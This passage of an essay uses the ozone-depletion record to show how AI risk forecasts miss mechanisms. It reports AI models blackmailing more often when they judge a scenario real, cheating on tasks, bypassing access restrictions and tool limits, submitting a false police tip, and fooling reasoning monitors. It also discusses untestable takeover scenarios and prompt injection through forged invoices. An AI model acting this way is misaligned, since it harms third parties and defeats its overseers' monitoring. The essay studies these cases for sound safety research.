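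Unlike chlorine, an AI model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. In a version of the blackmail experiment, Lynch and colleagues told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the scenario was real. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario seemed real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was probably being tested. Schoen and colleagues found that their models more often mentioned being tested after training, and that such reasoning itself lowered the rate of covert actions. Some of the fall in that rate from 13% to 0.4% may therefore reflect recognition of the test.

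Capability tests can also underestimate a model's real ability. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 that checked for this. A review of the model's written reasoning made deliberate underperformance seem unlikely, but it also revealed many cases of cheating on the tasks. Howard and Evenson could rule out an effect of their tube wall by changing the wall and getting the same result. An evaluator can similarly vary the signs that a scenario is artificial, but a more capable model may detect signs that the evaluator has missed.

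**Time to correct.** Most of the damage from CFCs built up slowly, although the Antarctic loss went from small to obvious in about six years. Some AI harms, such as fraud, appear within weeks, and a company can withdraw the model responsible if it controls every copy. Other harms leave less time. If AI speeds up AI research, advances in AI capabilities lead to faster advances, a feedback that CFCs never had. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI itself probably accounts for most of the speedup.

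Outsiders also see less of the evidence on AI risk than they did on ozone. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Chemical manufacturers paid for part of Howard and Evenson's work, but anyone could read and check the result, which roughly doubled the forecast damage from the manufacturers' product.

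### What the separate experiments can support

Companies usually set thresholds for AI capability and add safeguards when a model crosses one. Murray and colleagues object that this never measures the risk, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it or whether it is enough. A written model of the risk at least lets experts find the exact factor on which they disagree. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that Bayesian methods, which start from expert opinion and revise it with each new result, let the estimate improve as evaluators test new AI models. An estimate with a wide range can still be useful, as it was for ozone, where a forecast of 2% to 20% loss was good enough to justify banning spray cans.

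Some numerical forecasts about AI have also done reasonably well. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon on software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. By March this already looked too low. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the newest model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66. In November METR found a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to the original prediction, although METR had changed the tasks.

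That success concerns a trend in test results, and the cyberattack models need much more. Their ranges reflect a few experts' judgments about the listed factors, with little public data on failed attacks to correct them. The ranges are useful for comparing two safeguards within one model. As estimates of total harm, they have the same defect as the 1979 ozone range and rest on weaker measurements. The spray-can decision also worked because even the lowest figure justified a cheap action, and a range for AI risk supports a decision in the same way only if its low end is enough to justify the action.

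*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of unintended goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers wanted to find language, relied on striking anecdotes and read human intentions into behaviour that had simpler explanations. The paper finds the same habits in studies of scheming: researchers use too few control conditions, rely on weak theory and take their conclusion for granted by using words such as "wants" or "pretends". If a model blackmails someone after experimenters have removed almost every alternative, the result may show how the model continues a suggestive story.

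This is a strong objection to treating 96% as a frequency. The figure comes from one scenario designed to produce the behaviour, and it has no known relation to how often real users create similar conditions. The objection is weaker against the claim that the behaviour can occur. A company that gives a model access to its email cares whether the model sends a threatening message, however the process that wrote it is best described.

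Evidence that something can happen is also a reason to study it further. The fast reaction of HCl with chlorine nitrate on laboratory walls was no basis for an ozone forecast, but it was a good reason to measure the reaction on ice. Similarly, the blackmail result justifies better-controlled experiments and monitoring of real use, but it is not a basis for estimating the probability of disaster.

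Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the most important test, whether an AI that could take control from people would do so, cannot be run safely. An AI too weak to take control can be tested and corrected, but its situation differs from that of an AI that could succeed. If the test offers a real opportunity to take control, failure is the catastrophe. If experimenters fake the opportunity, an AI capable enough to be dangerous may detect the fake. More experiments on weaker systems do not solve this problem, because none of them tests an AI that could succeed.

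Ozone chemists did not face quite this problem, because they could reproduce polar ice in a small chamber once they knew to try, and the ER-2 aircraft could fly through the damaged air without making it worse. But the argument applies mainly to an AI that seizes control. It matters less for cyberattacks or job losses, which would appear on a smaller scale first. It also assumes that a system's behaviour changes sharply once it could take control. The blackmail experiment, in which behaviour varied with signs of testing, makes such a change more believable, but it does not establish that current training methods would produce a system that seeks control. The argument is best taken as a reason not to treat good results from weaker systems as proof that a much stronger one is safe.

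Forecasts that go straight from AI capability to harm will usually be too high, because they leave out slow deployment and people's responses to accidents. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that harm comes mainly from deployment, and that deployment is slow where mistakes are costly. Hospitals and courts still mostly use simple statistical tools, partly because of experience with tools that failed. A commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection. People also respond to accidents. After automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market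 crash in 2010, regulators introduced new limits that halt trading.

Leaving a process out of a forecast can make the predicted harm too small or too large. Without surface reactions, forecasts underestimated ozone loss from CFCs and overestimated it from aircraft. The steady-state ozone forecasts also left out any human response, because they assumed that emissions would continue. Governments ended the emissions partly because of those forecasts, so expecting people to respond to a risk is a poor reason to disregard a warning that might prompt them to do so.

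Narayanan and Kapoor draw their examples of slow adoption from hospitals, self-driving cars and the spread of electricity. AI companies don't face those delays when they use AI to write code and run experiments, and Udinmwen reports that some researchers now use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Criminals don't wait for regulators' approval either. Social responses are therefore a good reason to lower forecasts of harm from medical or legal AI, but a much weaker reason to lower forecasts of harm from cyberattacks or from the use of AI to speed up AI research.

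## Checking an AI risk forecast for missing mechanisms

Much of what went wrong with the ozone forecasts was visible in the assessments themselves, which mentioned surface reactions that nobody had properly measured. A careful outsider could have found those passages and asked what they meant for the forecast. The ozone record suggests six checks for reading an AI risk forecast in the same way, though they can't reveal a mechanism that no one has thought of.

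| Check | In the ozone forecasts | Sign of neglect in an AI forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Record the conditions of each test | Chemists stated the temperature for each rate constant, and the pressure where it mattered | A success rate appears without the tools, instructions or safeguards involved |
| List what the forecast excludes, and why | The 1977 list omitted the reaction between the two chlorine reservoirs | The forecaster names no excluded routes, or gives no reasons |
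| Ask when each exclusion would fail | The 1977 screening argument held only in sunlight | The reasons cover normal operation only |
| Run integrated tests | Modellers compared their results with air at middle latitudes, not with the polar spring | All the evidence comes from tests of single steps |
| Keep monitoring that does not rely on the forecast | Observers at Halley Bay measured ozone whatever the models predicted | Monitors search only where the forecaster expects harm |
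| Reserve some probability for omissions | Assessors called unknown chemistry unquantifiable and left it out of the range | The risk from the listed mechanisms appears as the total risk |

### Test conditions and exclusions

An AI test result needs a description of its setting, including the model version, its instructions, the tools it could use and the safeguards in force, because an average can hide all of these. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues illustrate the problem with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. One does worse as the road gets more winding and another as the fog gets thicker, so a passenger who checks the route and the weather can tell when to trust them. Two others fail in ways that fit no simple pattern. Zhou and colleagues use the term "valid operating range" for the set of tasks on which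 a system is predictably correct and safe.

AI risk forecasts often apply test results to conditions that weren't tested. For example, a programmer might supervise a coding agent throughout an evaluation, while a company plans to run the same agent unsupervised overnight. The result is then weak evidence about the company's risk, however many times the evaluators repeated the test.

Exclusions are easiest to handle when the forecaster states them. In a pilot report on its models of summer 2025, Anthropic considered only harm caused largely by a model's own actions and left out deliberate misuse by people. Readers who want the total risk therefore know to look elsewhere for the rest.

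An exclusion is more dangerous when nobody has noticed it. Anthropic's first full risk report, in February 2026, left out the platforms where contractors chat with its models to give feedback. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off on those platforms. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the chats were short. But it raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low, and it now thinks other unknown gaps of this kind are more likely.

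METR (2026) reviewed the same February report's argument about AI research and found a different gap. It concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion, criticised the size and framing of a survey on how people used the models, and objected that the argument missed a possible route to substantially faster AI research. Outside reviewers can find such a gap by examining the argument, but they are much less likely to find a filter that is switched off on an internal platform. A company therefore also needs someone to compare the list of exclusions with the systems it runs.

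The third check is to describe a situation in which the reason for each exclusion would be false. Suppose a forecaster leaves out harm to outside websites because the company tests its agents on a closed network. That reason fails if someone sets up the network wrongly. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

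Anthropic had not anticipated this in its tests before release, which never included a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no solution within the permitted systems. The company has since added tests for that combination and expects that other gaps remain. Anyone asking when an exclusion fails should therefore also consider several unusual conditions at once, since the ozone hole too required a combination that nobody had modeled.

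### A worked example with two omissions

The numbers in this example are invented. A company lets an AI agent pay its invoices, and a forecaster estimates the chance that the agent will cause a loss of more than $1 million within a year. The forecaster has test results for four steps, and the probability of each step is conditional on the previous steps having happened.

| Step | Estimate | Range |
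|---|---|---|
| A restriction blocks the agent from making an urgent payment | 80% | 70–90% |
| The agent works around the restriction instead of stopping | 20% | 10–30% |
| The workaround sends a large sum to the wrong account | 25% | 15–35% |
| The company's monitoring software misses the payment | 50% | 40–60% |

Multiplying the estimates gives 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2%. Multiplying the low values gives 0.4%, and the high values give 5.7%. This range is generous, because the four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong by that much in the same direction.

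The forecaster has assumed that the agent takes instructions only from staff. But the agent also reads invoices, and a criminal could hide instructions in one. Suppose this route has an 8% chance of causing such a loss, independently of the first. The chance that at least one of the two routes causes a loss is

1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.08) = 0.098

or 9.8%, well above the top of the range.

Suppose the forecaster has instead overlooked a safeguard. The bank holds large transfers for a day, and staff reverse nine out of ten wrong ones in that time. With only the original route, the risk falls to 0.2%, which is below the range.

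| What the calculation includes | Chance of a large loss |
|---|---|
| The four tested steps | 2.0% |
| The four steps and forged invoices | 9.8% |
| The four steps and the bank's delay | 0.2% |
| All of these | 1.0% |

Correcting both omissions gives 1.0%, which is back inside the range. The original forecast would then look reasonable, but only because two errors cancelled. That cancellation also depends on staff noticing payments for forged invoices. If they miss these payments because the paperwork looks normal, the delay helps only with the first route and the total is 8.2%.

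If better tests of the four steps had halved the width of every range, the forecast would have narrowed to between 1.0% and 3.5% and looked more reliable, but both omissions would have remained. Like the ozone modellers, the forecaster could not have guessed whether the forecast was too high or too low.

The second and third checks give a reviewer a reasonable chance of finding the forged invoices. One reason given for an exclusion, "The agent takes instructions only from staff", stops being true as soon as the agent follows something an outsider wrote. To find the bank's delay, the reviewer has to ask what would happen after the last listed step, which people looking for dangers may forget to do.

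### An integrated test of help with biology

An integrated test can expose an omission that no one has identified beforehand. Forecasts of biological risk are good candidates for such a test because AI models outperform experts on many written tests of laboratory knowledge, and forecasters may assume that the models would help a beginner to a similar degree.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption in a laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the models' usual filters on dangerous biology. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI. For eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for the steps of making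 a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they produced was harmless. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner.

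Comparing single stages with complete tasks is more informative. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and the AI group had a higher completion rate in 21 of them. The exception was the final stage of assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Someone who had seen only the early-stage results would have expected the AI group to finish the tasks more often.

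Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn manual skills, such as keeping samples sterile, more easily from a demonstration than from text. If so, forecasts based on written tests left out the difficulty of laboratory work as a protective factor.

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. At 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished instead of four. That predicted rate was clearly too high, but the trial is much weaker evidence about how much AI multiplies a beginner's chances. The forecasters expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25. The measured factor was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so 2.25 is still possible. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the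 odds.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks in an analysis they planned after the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, but no benefit or a doubling of the chance of success is also plausible.

The trial was also only partly integrated. Unlike written tests, it combined the model, the person and the laboratory equipment. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and kept the tasks separate, so nobody had to carry one project from start to finish. This made the trial easier than reality, although participants also could not study between sessions or ask another person for help, which made it harder.

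Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. The trial studied beginners, and a trained biologist might be better at spotting a model's mistakes. It also used models from mid-2025, so a forecaster would need to repeat it to find out how much current models help.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Observing AI models in use can reveal behaviour that no evaluator thought to test for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes such behaviour by several Claude models. Some exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Others submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool.

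Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. On a page with a police tip form for an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, the model submitted a tip saying it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

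The instructions in effect listed the harmful actions that somebody had foreseen, and the list was incomplete. The harm stayed small because of a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. A forecast that listed only Anthropic's own safeguards would have missed this protection, and one that assumed every website had such a filter would be too optimistic.

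These cases show that recent models sometimes work around restrictions on real websites, including government ones, without anyone setting up a scenario to provoke them. Anthropic attributes most of this behaviour to what it calls persistence: when a model cannot complete a task as given, it looks for a way around the obstacle. This supports the second step of the invented invoice example but does not provide a number for it, because the report omits the total number of comparable tasks needed to calculate how often the behaviour occurs. The cases also come from evaluations and internal use, which may differ from customer use.

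The cases also do not show that the models were pursuing hidden goals. Anthropic thinks that Haiku was only producing example content. It judged all four kinds of behaviour significantly less severe than the earlier security incidents, and the behaviour had minimal real-world impact. The cases do not justify a forecast of catastrophe, but their small impact does not show that agents with access to more important systems would do little harm.

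Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) provides a rate from one test, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the permitted scope that affected real people and organisations. If the runs are treated as independent, the sample is consistent with a true rate of about 11–35%. But the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the security safeguards of Anthropic's general releases, so a forecaster who applied the 21% to an office assistant would be ignoring the first check.

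### Looking where the forecast expects nothing

Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The tip had been in the website's records all along, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them.

The company's search for the more serious incidents had a similar weakness. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from security evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and one of them contained a fourth incident. Anthropic came across the missing set while gathering material for METR to investigate. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many with no obvious connection to security, and found no further case of similar severity. The wider search is much better evidence than the first because its scope depended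 less on where the company expected trouble. Ozone researchers had likewise concentrated on an altitude of 40 kilometres because their models predicted the loss there.

A monitor can also fail by relying on a false assumption made by the AI it watches. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the most worrying of the four incidents. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. Monitors that block harmful actions as they happen did catch such behaviour in Anthropic's tests. A forecaster should therefore not count two monitors as separate protection if both would fail for the same reason.

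Records kept by outsiders are useful because a developer cannot quietly drop an incident from them, but they can include only incidents that someone has reported. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers incidents from April to July 2026 but not the one from January, which Anthropic had not yet announced. Website owners are better placed to notice something new, if they can recognise an AI agent's visit and know whom to tell.

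After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring is reliable. This protects outsiders but makes the evaluations less like real use, and therefore worse as integrated tests. Anthropic has also built tools that, in its own trials, blocked every case in its report. The tools are a sensible repair, but blocking known cases is weak evidence that they would block unknown ones.

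### How much probability to reserve

Even a forecaster who makes all these checks will miss something. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the harm and A for the argument being sound, with ¬A meaning that it is flawed. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

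A forecast normally gives only P(X | A), the probability of outcome X if the forecast's argument A is sound. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the total chance of disaster is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, which the report did not calculate.

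A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Long arguments are more likely to contain an error. One safety case for a particle accelerator had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

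"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes flaws in the underlying theory, in the model built from it and in the calculations. The missing ozone chemistry was mostly a flaw in the model, since the theory of reaction rates was sound and the calculations were correct. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954 had a similar flaw. Its designers expected an explosion of 4–8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy.

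In the invoice example, suppose the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the four steps cover everything important. If the chance of a large loss is 10% when they do not, the total is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

and more than half of it comes from the reserve. If the chance in the second case is only 1%, the total is 1.8%, slightly less than the original estimate. Ord and colleagues note that allowing for a flawed argument reliably raises a forecast only when the calculated probability is extremely low. It lowers forecasts that are extremely high.

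The obvious objection is that the reserve is arbitrary. With a 20% chance of a flaw, the total for the invoices could be anything from 1.6% to 21.6%, depending on P(X | ¬A), for which nobody has data. Forecasters could therefore pick a value that makes the total as frightening or comforting as they want. Ord and colleagues concede that both P(¬A) and P(X | ¬A) are very hard to estimate.

This is a good reason to report the reserve separately from the total, but it does not justify leaving the reserve out, which amounts to setting it at zero. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme example of a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a particle accelerator would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning is so much larger that the exact figure hardly matters. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the engineers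 who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials either, and that managers still had to choose on the basis of expert judgement, because doing nothing was one of the options.

Working backwards from a decision makes the reserve less arbitrary. Suppose the company would require a second person to approve large payments if the risk exceeded 5%. With an 80% chance that the four steps are enough, the total risk exceeds 5% only if the chance of a loss in the remaining cases is above 17%. People who disagree about the reserve then only have to decide whether it is above 17%, which is easier than agreeing on a value. Ord and colleagues did something similar for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed,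 the chance of destroying the Earth if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%.

A forecaster can shrink the reserve by finding a second argument that does not share the first one's weak points. The ozone modelling groups could not give one another such an argument because they all used much the same list of reactions. Asking one AI model to answer as five different experts has the same drawback.

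### Which suspected omissions deserve investigation

Anyone can object to any forecast by saying that it may have missed something. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that their formula would prohibit even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this is harmless. They answer that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it is just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two possibilities cancel. Likewise, if someone says only that AI might do something unexpected, the unexpected thing could just as easily prevent harm, and the claim belongs in the general reserve.

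A suspected omission deserves its own investigation when someone can describe what would happen, under which conditions, and what measurement would show that it does not matter. It should also be large enough to change a decision. By 1985 the reaction of HCl with chlorine nitrate met this standard, but the measurement had not yet been made.

The forecast that AI "agents may behave badly online" is too vague to test. Evaluators could use copies of real websites to test a more specific one within days, such as "An agent will submit false information to a public body if its instructions do not mention forms." Anthropic says its case studies of misbehaving agents are meant to provide this kind of specificity. With examples of an agent altering records, hiding a change to code or mislabelling a transcript, developers can measure how often similar things happen and build safeguards against them.

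Other people are better suited than the forecasters to look for gaps in a forecast. Ord and colleagues recommend a separate "red team", which tries to demonstrate a risk while another team attempts an objective assessment, with several rounds of criticism between them. For AI, the red team should also look for missing safeguards and hold them to the same standard. "People will adapt" is as vague as "something may go wrong", but anyone can check whether a bank holds large transfers for a day.

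Many specific suspicions will turn out to be wrong, as the solar theory of the ozone hole did. But that theory made a clear prediction, so measurements could rule it out.
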